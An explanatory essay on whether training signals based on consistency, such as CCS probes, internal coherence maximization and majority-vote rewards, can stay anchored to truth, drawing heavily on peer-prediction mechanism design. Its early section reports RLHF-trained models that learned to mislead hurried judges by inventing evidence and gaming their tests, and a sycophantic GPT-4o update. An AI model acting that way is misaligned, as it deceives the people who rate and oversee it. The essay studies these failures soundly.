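# Can consistency-based training signals without ground truth stay anchored to truth?

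## What a consistency signal is and what it would take to track truth

A large language model starts as a pretrained model, a neural network trained only to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This training gives the network a lot of knowledge but does not make it answer questions truthfully, because much of what people write is wrong and a good predictor of text will continue a mistake as readily as a fact. So developers train the model further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two further stages for ChatGPT. The model is first fine-tuned on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and each update makes highly rated responses more likely.

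Both stages depend on someone knowing what a good answer looks like. Ground truth means the correct answers, held by someone outside the system being trained, such as an answer key or the result of an experiment. A consistency signal is meant to work without ground truth. It is a loss, score or reward (training lowers a loss and raises a reward) that depends only on how a model's outputs or internal states agree with one another. True answers agree with one another, so they should do well on such a measure, but many false answers do well too.

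### Why train without correct answers

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) argues that a model trained to imitate people may reproduce their errors, and a model trained on people's ratings may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. Using a larger model probably won't fix this, because the problem is the training target.

Expert answer keys have the same weakness once the questions get hard. FutureHouse, a company that builds literature-research agents, checked the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions for language models. It found about 29% of them incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question. Scale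 AI, which helped make the exam, later ran its own check and got 18%, according to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*.

Training against flawed judgement can also make the judgement worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward imitates human ratings, and then paid people to judge the results. The judges had three minutes for a question about a long passage and ten for a computer program. After training, approval rose by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points on the passage questions and 14.3 on the programs, while correctness barely changed. In one passage set-up, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained models had learned, for example, to invent supporting evidence and to write programs that passed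 the judges' own simple tests. The models were small by present standards, and judges without a time limit might have done better, but most rating schemes can only afford hurried judges.

A milder version appeared in a product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o with a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, alongside several other changes. The model became noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and validating their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and judged that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a mechanism in which labellers tend to prefer responses that accept a question's premise, so the reward comes to favour agreement in general. If that happens, optimisation can make the model agree with users more than any labeller favoured.

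Labellers' preference for agreeable responses varies by dataset and by the kind of claim being judged. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded three public sets of human preferences and measured how much more often the preferred response was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one. The margins were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common outcome in all three sets. The margins were often largest where the user was right and agreement was justified. On mistaken moral claims, the margin was 23.4 points in one dataset and slightly negative in another. Because the preference is this uneven, the stronger case for training without labels rests on the errors people don't see rather than on a general claim that they reward flattery.

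In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe tasks that have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of safety experiments implies about a more advanced AI. They argue that training for approval on such tasks concentrates a model's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Collecting more labels does little about this, because averaging removes random errors but not the errors reviewers share.

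Another, more hopeful reason is that the model may already know the answer. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which five people saw pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and judged which was more likely the man's. Their labels were perfectly consistent and 60% correct. A pretrained model supplied with correct labels reached 80%, so the people's labels would have been a poor guide to what the model could do. Unsupervised elicitation tries to get a model to apply a concept it already has, such as correctness, without labelled examples. It can't recover knowledge the model lacks, so in the rest of this discussion "truth" means truth as far as the model can tell.

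### Where consistency can be measured

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method of Burns and colleagues, uses consistency inside a model. It trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activations, to give a claim and its negation probabilities that add up to one. Internal coherence maximization (ICM) uses consistency across a set of labels. It searches for labels that a pretrained model can easily predict from one another and that break no simple logical rule. Other methods compare answers. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) compares several samples from one model, while *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) compares answers from different models. The cross-model approach is related to peer prediction, an older method that pays people according to how their reports relate to other people's.

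Agreement among a model's answers is some evidence that they are correct. Sampling a model many times and taking its most common answer reliably beats taking a single answer, and *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* explains this by the support of many independent samples. That explanation depends heavily on the samples being independent, but samples from one model share its weights and training data. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that rewards based on agreement can reinforce mistakes that all the outputs share.

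Each kind of measurement can also be satisfied without any knowledge. A probe that gives every claim and its negation a probability of 0.5 satisfies the rule that the two must add up to 1, so Burns and colleagues added a second term to their loss that penalises probabilities near 0.5. Labels are perfectly predictable if they are all the same, so ICM adds logical rules to exclude that case. A model that answers "yes" to every question is consistent across all its samples.

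### Three questions about any consistency signal

Closing such loopholes is necessary, but it can't show that what remains is truth. Showing that requires answering three separate questions: whether truth is one of the best-scoring solutions, whether it is the only one, and, if it isn't, whether training happens to pick it.

The correct answer may not be among those that score highest on a consistency signal. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a problem in 60 samples out of 100. A majority-vote reward, which is 1 for matching the most common answer and 0 otherwise, then gives the correct answer 0. Similarly, a probe can't find a feature that tracks truth if the model has none. Burns and colleagues note that their probing method needs a model that can evaluate a claim and does so while processing it.

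Even when the true answers get the top score, other sets of answers may get it too. The simplest example is a relabelling, which renames the answers consistently, such as by swapping true and false everywhere. This preserves every agreement. The same problem arises in speech recognition. *Sequence-Level Unsupervised Training in Speech Recognition* (2026) requires labels to be distinguishable as a condition for learning without transcripts. If exchanging one label for another leaves the probabilities of label sequences unchanged, unlabelled data cannot separate them.

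When several solutions score equally well on the signal, which one is chosen depends on the starting point, the optimiser, the wording of the prompt and, above all, which features are most salient to the model. A salient feature is a property of the inputs that the model represents strongly, whether or not it relates to truth. A comment's sentiment or political slant can be salient, and the hope is that correctness is too. Salience depends on both the model and the task description. To show a failure, Wen and colleagues built a poetry contest in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. That rule is coherent, but the pretrained model did not already associate "better poem" with the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing.

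When reporters are paid for agreeing with each other, the corresponding idea is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no reporter can gain by changing only their own. If everyone else always says yes, a reporter who says no loses the payment, so always saying yes, whatever the truth, is an equilibrium. Honest reporting may be one too. A designer has to check whether it is, whether it pays more than always saying yes, and whether real reporters would settle on it.

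Different evidence bears on each question. A proof can show that truth scores best on a consistency signal, or that something else scores equally well. High accuracy on a benchmark shows which solution training reached on that dataset, but not how many other solutions would have scored the same on the signal.

### Four questions, four labellings

A toy example with four yes/no questions illustrates the difference: whether cats are mammals (yes), whether 22 + 59 is 237 (no), whether 22 + 59 is 81 (yes), and whether whales are fish (no). Each prompt also includes the opinion of Alice, who is right about the animals and wrong about the sum. We can compare the true labels with three alternatives: answering yes to everything, flipping every true label, and matching Alice's opinion.

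Three checks need no answer key. The negation check completes each question once with "yes" and once with "no", and requires exactly one completion to count as true. The sum check allows at most one answer to a sum to count as right. The and/or check extends each labelling to compound claims, so that "A and B" must get a yes exactly when both parts do, and "A or B" exactly when at least one does.

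| Labelling | Cats are mammals | 22 + 59 = 237 | 22 + 59 = 81 | Whales are fish | Correct | Negation check | Sum check | And/or check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | yes | no | yes | no | 4 | pass | pass | pass |
| All yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 2 | pass | fail | pass |
| Flipped | no | yes | no | yes | 0 | pass | pass | fail |
| Alice's opinion | yes | yes | no | no | 2 | pass | pass | pass |

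The negation check excludes nothing here. Even "all yes" passes, because answering yes to a question means counting its "no" completion as false. The problem extends beyond this example. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that for any yes/no feature of the questions, some probe follows that feature and gets the best possible score on the CCS loss.

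The sum check rules out "all yes", which accepts both 237 and 81. It misses the flipped labels because exactly one of the two sums is right, and flipping the labels still marks exactly one as right. Adding a third candidate, 22 + 59 = 91, would expose the flip too, because the flipped labels would mark both wrong sums as right. Whether a check catches an error can depend on small details of the dataset.

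The and/or check catches the flip more generally. "Cats are mammals and 22 + 59 = 237" is false, so the flipped labelling marks it yes. But it also marks "cats are mammals" no, and a claim joined by "and" can't be true when one of its parts is false. Burns and colleagues proposed this check as a way to detect the flip in principle, but in their evaluations they scored each probe both ways round and kept the higher accuracy, which uses one small piece of ground truth.

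Alice's opinion about the sum is wrong but coherent, so she passes every consistency check. As long as her views on compound claims follow from her views on the parts, logical checks alone will never reveal the error. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to persist even with stricter checks. Such checks could rule out a meaningless cue, such as a random word at the end of each prompt, because random words don't obey the logic of "and", but they wouldn't rule out the beliefs of a reasonably sensible person, which do.

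With graded scores, the true labels can score worse than another set of labels instead of tying with it. Suppose a model sees three labels that copy Alice and has to predict the fourth. Copying her again may well be easier than doing the arithmetic, which would make her labels more predictable than the true ones. Similarly, repeated samples could agree more often when they copy a stated opinion than when each works out a hard problem afresh.

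How much this matters depends on how many features like Alice's opinion a real model contains. Burns and colleagues conjectured that few features besides truth would have the right logical structure. Farquhar and colleagues think there are many, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. Such features can exist without anyone writing an opinion into the prompt. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) lists human beliefs and political leaning among the features that may be more salient than truth. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* warns that simple label-free methods may fail where some consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong.

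## Paying reporters for agreement, and why empty reports can pay best

Organisers use peer prediction to collect answers they can't check, such as whether a restaurant is good or what a picture shows. In the simplest scheme, output agreement, two people report on the same item without talking to each other, and each earns 1 if their reports match and 0 if they don't.

Output agreement has worked on a large scale. In the ESP game, which von Ahn and Dabbish introduced in 2004, two players saw the same image, typed words related to it, and scored points when their words matched. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, report that the game collected labels for more than a hundred million images. But they also point out that a player who recognises a woodcock has good reason to type "bird", because the partner may not know the species.

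### When honesty pays under output agreement

Suppose the true answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no, and each of two reporters independently sees it correctly 80% of the time. (Economists call what a reporter privately sees a signal, which is unrelated to a consistency signal.) If both report what they saw, they match when both are right or both are wrong, with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If both always say yes, they match every time and earn 1.

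Honesty is still an equilibrium here, since neither reporter gains by lying if the other is honest. Someone who saw yes thinks the truth is yes with probability 0.8, so the peer saw yes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Reporting yes therefore earns 0.68 on average, and reporting no earns 0.32. The same holds in reverse for someone who saw no. However, both reporters would earn more if they both switched to "always yes".

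Now suppose that 90% of items are yes. A reporter can see no because the item really is a no (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08) or because they misread a yes (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18). So even after seeing no, the reporter should think the truth is yes with probability 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, and that the peer saw yes with probability about 0.62. Reporting yes now pays 0.62 on average and honestly reporting no pays 0.38, so honest reporting is no longer an equilibrium. The organiser loses the rare negative reports, which are often the ones they most want. For example, a buyer who has a bad experience with an online seller of excellent reputation will still expect the next buyer to be satisfied.

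The balanced case is also fragile, because real evidence comes in degrees. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, consider graders who see an essay's quality on a continuous scale but can only report "high" or "low". In their example, quality varies around an average of 0, each grader sees it with some error, and the organiser asks graders to report "high" if they see a quality above 0.1. A grader who sees 0.11 should therefore say high. But the typical essay is worse than that, so the grader puts the chance that a peer saw more than 0.1 at only about 0.48, and saying low pays better. Once graders close to the line do this, the effective line moves up, perhaps to 0.13. The same reasoning then applies to graders just above 0.13, and the line keeps moving until everyone calls every essay low. Only a line at exactly 0 is an equilibrium, and any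 deviation from 0 starts the same kind of drift. The 80% example avoids this because every reporter in it has equally strong evidence one way or the other, so no one's evidence is close to the line.

According to Waggoner and Chen, output agreement can reliably extract common knowledge, meaning what every reporter knows, knows that the others know, and so on. They prove that, for any question, there is an equilibrium in which reporters give the answer that their common knowledge supports, and anyone who alone gives a different answer loses money. They also prove that no scheme without verification can guarantee anything more specific unless the organiser assumes something about who knows what. To show this, they consider one well-informed reporter whose peers see nothing informative. The peers' reports can't vary with the facts, so no payment based on those reports can make the informed reporter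 strictly prefer a different answer when the facts differ. This result doesn't apply to the 80% example because we assumed a particular relation between what the two reporters see.

Another of their examples shows how far agreement can drift from what people know. I will call the reporters Ann and Ben.

Situation A has probability 0.40 and the answer in it is no, while situations B (0.35) and C (0.25) both have the answer yes. Ann can tell A from the other two, so she always knows the answer. Ben can only tell whether the situation is C. When it isn't, he thinks no is slightly more likely (0.53) and honestly says no. When Ann knows the answer is yes, she puts the chance of B at 0.58, so she expects Ben to say no and says no herself to match him. Ann therefore always says no, and Ben's best reply is to always say no too, even though the answer is yes 60% of the time and both of them are certain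 of it in situation C.

### Paying for a forecast of the peer's report

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) fixes the failure on lopsided questions. The organiser uses one person's report to forecast another's, and pays that person according to how good the forecast turns out to be, rather than whether the two reports match.

The payment uses a strictly proper scoring rule, a formula for paying forecasters once the outcome is known that gives them the highest expected pay only when they state the probability they believe. For example, if a forecaster gives an event probability q, the quadratic rule pays 2q − q² − (1 − q)² when the event happens and 2(1 − q) − q² − (1 − q)² when it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the true probability is p expects to earn 1 − 2p + 4pq − 2q². The slope of this in q is 4(p − q), so expected pay is highest only at q = p.

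Take the case where 90% of items are yes. From the 90% and the 80%, the organiser calculates that someone who saw yes should expect the peer to see yes with probability 0.78, and that someone who saw no should put it at 0.62. Reporters only say yes or no. The organiser turns a "yes" into the forecast 0.78 and a "no" into the forecast 0.62, then scores the forecast against what the peer reported. With two possible answers, the whole scheme fits in a two-by-two table, as Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, show. Under the quadratic rule, the payments are:

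| Own report | Peer says yes | Peer says no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.91 | −0.23 |
| No | 0.70 | 0.24 |

Someone who saw no still thinks the peer will probably say yes. But compared with reporting yes, reporting no earns only 0.20 less if the peer says yes and 0.47 more if the peer says no. If the peer is honest, someone who saw no earns 0.53 on average by saying so and 0.47 by lying. Someone who saw yes earns 0.66 by saying so and 0.60 by lying. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium again, and reporters don't need to do this arithmetic as long as they trust the organiser to do it.

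The margins are thin, but the organiser can multiply every payment by the same positive number, or add a constant, without changing which report is best. Multiplying by a large enough number also compensates reporters for the effort of looking. If the table is in dollars, looking at the item and reporting honestly earns only about 1.5 cents more than saying yes without looking. If looking takes ten cents' worth of effort, the organiser has to multiply the payments about sevenfold.

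The repair depends on two main assumptions. One is that different observations imply different forecasts, which Miller and colleagues call stochastic relevance. If reporters were right only half the time, they could learn nothing about the peer from what they saw, the two rows of the table would be identical, and no scoring rule could separate honest reports from lies. This requirement is mild and usually holds when good and bad items look different to reporters.

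The other assumption, that everyone including the organiser shares a common prior, is much more demanding. They must all hold the same beliefs about how often items are yes and how reliable observations are. In the table above, reporting no pays better for anyone who thinks the peer has less than a 0.70 chance of reporting yes. Suppose the organiser built the table for 90% yes, but a reporter thinks yes and no are equally common. If the reporter sees yes, they expect an honest peer to report yes with probability 0.68, and if they see no, with probability 0.32. Both are below 0.70, so the reporter does best by always reporting no.

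Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from past ratings, or asking reporters for their own beliefs before they see the item. With Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004), the organiser doesn't need to know the prior. Each person gives an answer and a forecast of other people's answers, and the method uses the forecasts in place of the prior (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016, *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*). The original version needs a very large number of respondents.

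These results also concern average pay, so they apply to reporters who care only about the average. The incentive changes if the organiser gives a fixed bonus for scores above some cut-off, or if the reporter dislikes risk. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, ask for a stronger guarantee, that honesty gives a reporter at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy does. They found that no existing mechanism naturally provides this without strong assumptions, and they designed a new one that does for yes/no observations.

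### Why empty reports survive

Honest reporting is an equilibrium under the scoring rule, but not the only one. In the table above, if the peer always says yes, reporting yes earns 0.91 and reporting no earns 0.70, so "always yes" is also an equilibrium. "Always no" is another, although it pays only 0.24. Honest reporters earn 0.63 on average, so two people who settle on "always yes" earn about 44% more while giving the organiser no information.

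Changing the payment table wouldn't remove the problem. Payments depend only on what people report. If everyone else ignores what they saw, a reporter's own observation doesn't help predict the other reports, so the reporter may as well ignore it too. Waggoner and Chen formalize this by treating the payment table as an ordinary game in which nobody has private information. Every equilibrium of that game corresponds to an uninformative equilibrium of the original scheme. By Nash's theorem, any game with finitely many players and answers has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random. So every scheme of this kind has an uninformative equilibrium, though in some of these equilibria the reporters answer at random instead of all saying the same thing.

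With yes/no reports and a single peer, empty reporting also pays more than honesty. Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, trace this to the incentives that make honesty work. For honesty to be the best choice after either observation, matching the peer's report must pay more than contradicting it, whether the peer says yes or no. Honest reporters sometimes fail to match, so they earn less on average than the larger of the two matching payments. Reporters who all give the answer with the larger matching payment receive it every time.

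In their example, customers rate plumbers. Four in five plumbers are good and satisfy 90% of customers, while the rest satisfy 15%. The scheme pays $1.54 for a positive report that matches another customer's, $2.62 for a matching negative report, and nothing for a mismatch. If other customers are honest, a customer earns about $1 more on average by reporting honestly than by lying, whether satisfied or not, and honest customers earn about $1.40 on average. But if all customers praise every plumber, each earns $1.54, and if they all complain, each earns $2.62.

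With at least four reporters, the organiser can make unanimous answers unstable by rewarding a report that agrees with all but one of the others. Later designs make honesty the best-paid equilibrium. But neither approach guarantees that reporters will settle on honesty.

### What people did in experiments

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) was the first controlled test of which equilibrium people choose. In it, 1,988 American workers recruited on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, played 861 games. Players imagined themselves as children at Halloween, visiting one of two equally likely types of house. M&M's made up 20% of the sweets in one type and 70% in the other, and the rest were gummy bears. Each player secretly received one sweet and told a clown which kind it was, and the clown paid according to everyone's claims. The same group played together for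 20 or 30 rounds. Players couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of the others' past claims. Each earned $1 plus their average reward, which ranged from $0.10 to $1.50.

In the first version, with three players, a matching claim of M&M's paid $1.50 and a matching claim of gummy bears paid $1.20, while honest play earned $0.91 on average. The share of games in which everyone always claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%. At most about 5% of games ended in honest play. The researchers then made both matching payments $1.50, hoping to make coordination harder. More players started out honest (32%, compared with 16% before), but 36% of games ended with everyone claiming gummy bears. Gummy bears were slightly more common, at 55% of sweets, and players said afterwards that they had deliberately used this to coordinate.

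Two four-player versions were designed to make collusion less attractive. In the first, unanimous claims were not an equilibrium. Fewer than 5% of games settled into a lopsided arrangement, such as three players always claiming one sweet and the fourth always claiming the other, and none settled into honest reporting. More than half of the players used a strategy close to tossing a coin. In the second, unanimous claims paid only $0.15, compared with $0.50 for honesty. Fewer than 2% of games settled into unanimous claims, and again none settled into honest reporting.

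That last result is weaker evidence against well-designed payments than it seems, because honest reporting did not earn a group the most money. When three players claimed M&M's and one claimed gummy bears, they earned an average of $1.15 each. This wasn't an equilibrium of a single round, but players who met for 30 rounds could have taken turns making the claim that paid badly. They actually averaged $0.57, which was still more than honest play would have paid.

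Gao and colleagues also paid some players a flat $0.90 a round, whatever they claimed. Two thirds of them were honest throughout. The researchers concluded that peer prediction may do harm where honesty takes no more effort than strategy, because the payments prompt people to look for a claim that pays better than the truth. Pay wasn't the only difference between the groups, since the players on flat pay also played alone and saw nobody else's claims.

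The design favoured collusion in other ways. Players only had to repeat what they had been given, so the payments had no effort to reward. The instructions stressed that any claim was acceptable and that the clown couldn't check it. Kong and colleagues object that players were told the payments but not that honesty was an equilibrium, whereas a real surveyor would encourage honest answers. Gao and colleagues themselves suggest reshuffling the groups after every round. Their experiment shows that people can find empty equilibria without talking, but not how often they would do so in a one-off survey.

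Studies in other settings have been more favourable. Gao and colleagues describe a 2012 survey by John and colleagues in which psychologists anonymously reported their own questionable research practices. Those given incentives based on the Bayesian truth serum admitted to more than the control group did. They were probably being more honest, although nobody could check the admissions. In *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings (2014) ran online opinion polls and found that peer prediction could perform about as well as prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes that can later be checked.

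*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 mechanisms and judges the evidence that they increase truth-telling to be limited and generally weak. Most are so complicated that respondents can't see how their answers affect their pay, so the pay can't influence those answers much.

In one of the most promising trials in Lehmann's review, Karger and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,284 people to different payment schemes for ten forecasting tasks. They told one group that it would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of a separate team of "superforecasters", people recruited for their forecasting skill. This group was significantly more accurate than people with no incentive for accuracy. But participants couldn't collude with the superforecasters, and may well have assumed that the team's forecasts would be close to the truth. The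 superforecasters also earned rewards for accuracy against real outcomes, so the trial's benchmark depended on ground truth.

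## When truthful reporting is the best-paid strategy

The schemes described so far calculate payments one item at a time. On a single item, two reporters who agree because they saw the same thing look the same as two who always say yes. Comparing reports across several items distinguishes the two cases, because reporters who always say yes give matching answers even when one is judging item B and the other item C.

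### Paying for agreement beyond chance

In 2013 Dasgupta and Ghosh turned this observation into a payment rule for yes/no questions. Suppose Ann and Ben both answer items A, B and C. The organiser pays each of them 1 if their answers to A match, then deducts 1 from each if Ann's answer to B matches Ben's answer to C. After both have answered, the organiser chooses at random which item to use as A, B and C.

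In the balanced example, where yes and no are equally common and each reporter sees the right answer 80% of the time, the average payments are:

| What Ann and Ben do | Match on the same item | Match on different items | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both always say yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Ann is honest, Ben always says yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both flip every answer | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
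| Ann is honest, Ben flips every answer | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.18 |

The rule also fixes the lopsided case, where 90% of items are yes, even if the organiser doesn't know that percentage. Honest reporters say yes 74% of the time in this case. Someone who saw no still expects the peer to say yes with probability 0.62. Saying yes would therefore gain them 0.62 in expected matches on the same item and lose 0.74 in expected matches across items, a net loss of 0.12. Saying no would gain 0.38 and lose 0.26, a net gain of 0.12. Honest pairs earn only 0.065 on average, because a peer's report is less informative on lopsided questions.

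The guarantee requires each reporter to be right more often than not. It also requires that the items be interchangeable, so that reporters can tell them apart only by what they see in them, and that each reporter get the items in a separate random order. If both reporters saw the same numbered list, they could say yes to every odd item and no to every even one. They would always match on the same item and match about half the time across items, so they would earn about 0.5, far more than they would by reporting honestly. Shuffling does not stop reporters from coordinating on cues inside the items themselves.

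Someone who doesn't look at the items earns nothing on average, so the rule also rewards effort, provided enough other people make it. If the effort of looking is equivalent to losing 0.10 and the organiser picks Ben at random from a crowd, Ann gains by looking only if more than about 56% of the crowd look and report honestly. Everyone giving up is therefore still an equilibrium, though a poorly paid one.

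### More than two answers

Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, gave a much shorter proof of the yes/no result and asked what happens with more answers. Their main tool is the Delta matrix. For each pair of observations i and j, it records how much more often the pair occurs on one item than across two items:

Δ(i, j) = P(Ann sees i and Ben sees j) − P(Ann sees i) × P(Ben sees j)

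In the balanced example, the entries of the matrix Δ are 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09 where the two reporters see the same thing and 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09 where they don't. Under the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule, average pay is the sum of the entries for which the two reports match. Honest reporters collect both positive entries and neither negative one, so no other strategy pays more. Every row and column of Δ sums to zero, so a reporter whose answers don't depend on the item always earns zero on average.

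With three or more answers, some of the positive entries can lie off the diagonal. Suppose Ann and Ben label photos of animals. A quarter show up as apes to any one reporter, a quarter as monkeys and half as leopards, and people often confuse apes with monkeys:

| Δ | Ben sees an ape | Ben sees a monkey | Ben sees a leopard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann sees an ape | 0.08 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| Ann sees a monkey | 0.04 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
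| Ann sees a leopard | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.24 |

If the organiser pays only for identical labels, honest reporters earn 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.24 = 0.40. If both call every ape and every monkey an "ape", they also collect the two entries of 0.04 and earn 0.48. Honest reporting is still an equilibrium, but it no longer earns the most, and in the better-paid equilibrium the organiser can't tell apes from monkeys.

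Shnayder and colleagues prove that the matching rule works when the world is categorical, meaning that each observation makes every other answer from the peer less likely. If the Delta matrix is symmetric, the rule works only in that case. A question such as whether an animal swims, flies or walks is probably categorical. Grades aren't, because a marker who gives an essay two out of five should expect more ones and threes from other markers, as well as more twos. The researchers used 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses to estimate a Delta matrix for each of 104 grading questions. Only about a third of the questions with three possible grades were categorical, and none of those with four or five were.

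The Correlated Agreement mechanism fixes this by changing what counts as a match. The organiser treats two reports as matching whenever their entry in the Delta matrix is positive, and otherwise follows the same procedure. "Ape" and "monkey" now match, so honest labellers earn the sum of the positive entries, 0.48. No strategy can earn more, because this sum includes every positive entry and no negative ones. The organiser needs to know only the signs in the matrix, so reporters may differ in skill as long as the signs are the same for every pair of reporters.

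However, calling every monkey an "ape" also earns 0.48. Shnayder and colleagues therefore distinguish several strengths of guarantee:

- Under a *strongly truthful* mechanism, honest reporting by both people pays strictly more than anything else the pair could do, except that they tie if both apply the same relabelling.
- Under an *informed truthful* mechanism, nothing pays more than honesty, and any arrangement in which someone's reports ignore what they saw pays strictly less. Other arrangements that use the observations may tie.
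- Under a *strictly truthful* mechanism, a reporter whose peer is honest loses money by any departure from honesty.

Correlated Agreement is always informed truthful. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (Zheng, Yu and Chen, 2021) restates the condition for it to be strictly truthful as well, which is that no two rows and no two columns of the sign matrix are identical. The animal table fails this condition because the rows for ape and monkey are both plus, plus, minus, so someone who saw a monkey loses nothing by reporting "ape". Grades from one to five can meet it because each grade is positively correlated with a different set of neighbouring grades.

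Strong truthfulness also requires that Ann and Ben have no way to rename the answers differently from each other while keeping every match and mismatch in place. If we set that possibility aside, Correlated Agreement was strongly truthful for roughly half of the 104 grading questions.

Shnayder and colleagues prove that for a matrix of this shape, no payments for pairs of reports are strongly truthful, even if the organiser knows every entry. Strong truthfulness requires that Ann lose if she alone swaps "ape" and "monkey", so the two exact matches (ape with ape, monkey with monkey) must together pay more than the two mixed pairs. But the reporters could instead merge the animals, all saying "ape" for both or all saying "monkey" for both. Merging replaces mixed pairs with exact matches, so the two ways of merging pay more on average than honesty does, and at least one of them must pay more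 than honesty.

An organiser who doesn't know the signs can estimate them from the reports. The organiser splits the items into two halves and scores each half with the signs estimated from the other, so that nobody's answer to an item affects the rule that scores it. Reporters could try to distort the estimate, but they can earn the most under the signs that honest reports would give. With enough items, no strategy earns more than a small margin above honest reporting. The number of items needed grows with the cube of the number of possible answers.

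Shnayder and colleagues cite simulations in which strategies spread according to how well they pay. Honesty was much more stable in these simulations under mechanisms that pay it best. This gives some reason to think the ranking of payments affects what people do, though simulated learners are a weak guide to real ones.

### Paying for information

Kong and Schoenebeck looked for the principle behind these rules. In *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016), they propose paying each person the mutual information between that person's reports and a peer's. Mutual information measures how much one quantity tells you about another. In Shannon's version it is

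I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) × log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

where the sum runs over all pairs of answers. The unit is the bit, the information in one fair coin toss. For honest reporters in the balanced example this comes to 0.68 × log₂(0.34/0.25) + 0.32 × log₂(0.16/0.25), or about 0.096 bits per item.

The incentive to report truthfully comes from a theorem called the data processing inequality. Ann's only information about what Ben saw comes from her own observation, so changing it before she reports, even at random, cannot add information about Ben's report and may destroy some. If she reports every yes truthfully but tosses a coin whenever she sees a no, her reports carry about 0.032 bits of information about Ben's, a third of what she earns by reporting truthfully. If she ignores the items, her reports carry no information about his.

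The inequality holds whatever Ben does, even if he is careless or lying, so honesty is a dominant strategy here, meaning that no other strategy pays Ann more. The Dasgupta-Ghosh rule lacks this property, because if Ben flips every answer, Ann does best by flipping hers too.

Honesty is strictly better only under further conditions. Ben's reports must carry some information, because otherwise every strategy earns Ann zero. Kong and Schoenebeck also guarantee a strict loss when the ratio P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) is different for every pair of observations. The balanced example fails this test, because the ratio is 1.36 whether both reporters see yes or both see no. But the test is stricter than necessary for Shannon's formula. If Ben is honest, Ann can blur two observations together without losing money only when both imply the same forecast of his report. In the example the forecasts are 0.68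 and 0.32, so any strategy other than a one-to-one relabelling lowers Ann's pay.

The older rules are special cases. If the organiser measures information by adding up the absolute values in the Delta matrix and halving the total, the balanced example gives 0.18, the same as the Dasgupta-Ghosh payment. This measure doesn't always fall when labellers merge categories, which explains the tie over the apes, where merging apes and monkeys leaves the total at 0.48. Shannon's formula gives 0.868 bits to honest labellers and 0.859 to labellers who both merge, a small but strict advantage for honesty. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof above, which covers only payments for pairs of reports and so doesn't apply to a logarithm of frequencies.

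Using the logarithm has two drawbacks. First, the organiser has to estimate the whole table of joint frequencies, and Kong and Schoenebeck's guarantee assumes an unlimited number of items. Second, mutual information measures how well Ann's reports predict Ben's, regardless of whether their reports tend to match or to be opposite. If Ann alone flips every answer, she still earns 0.096 bits, whereas under the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule she would earn −0.18.

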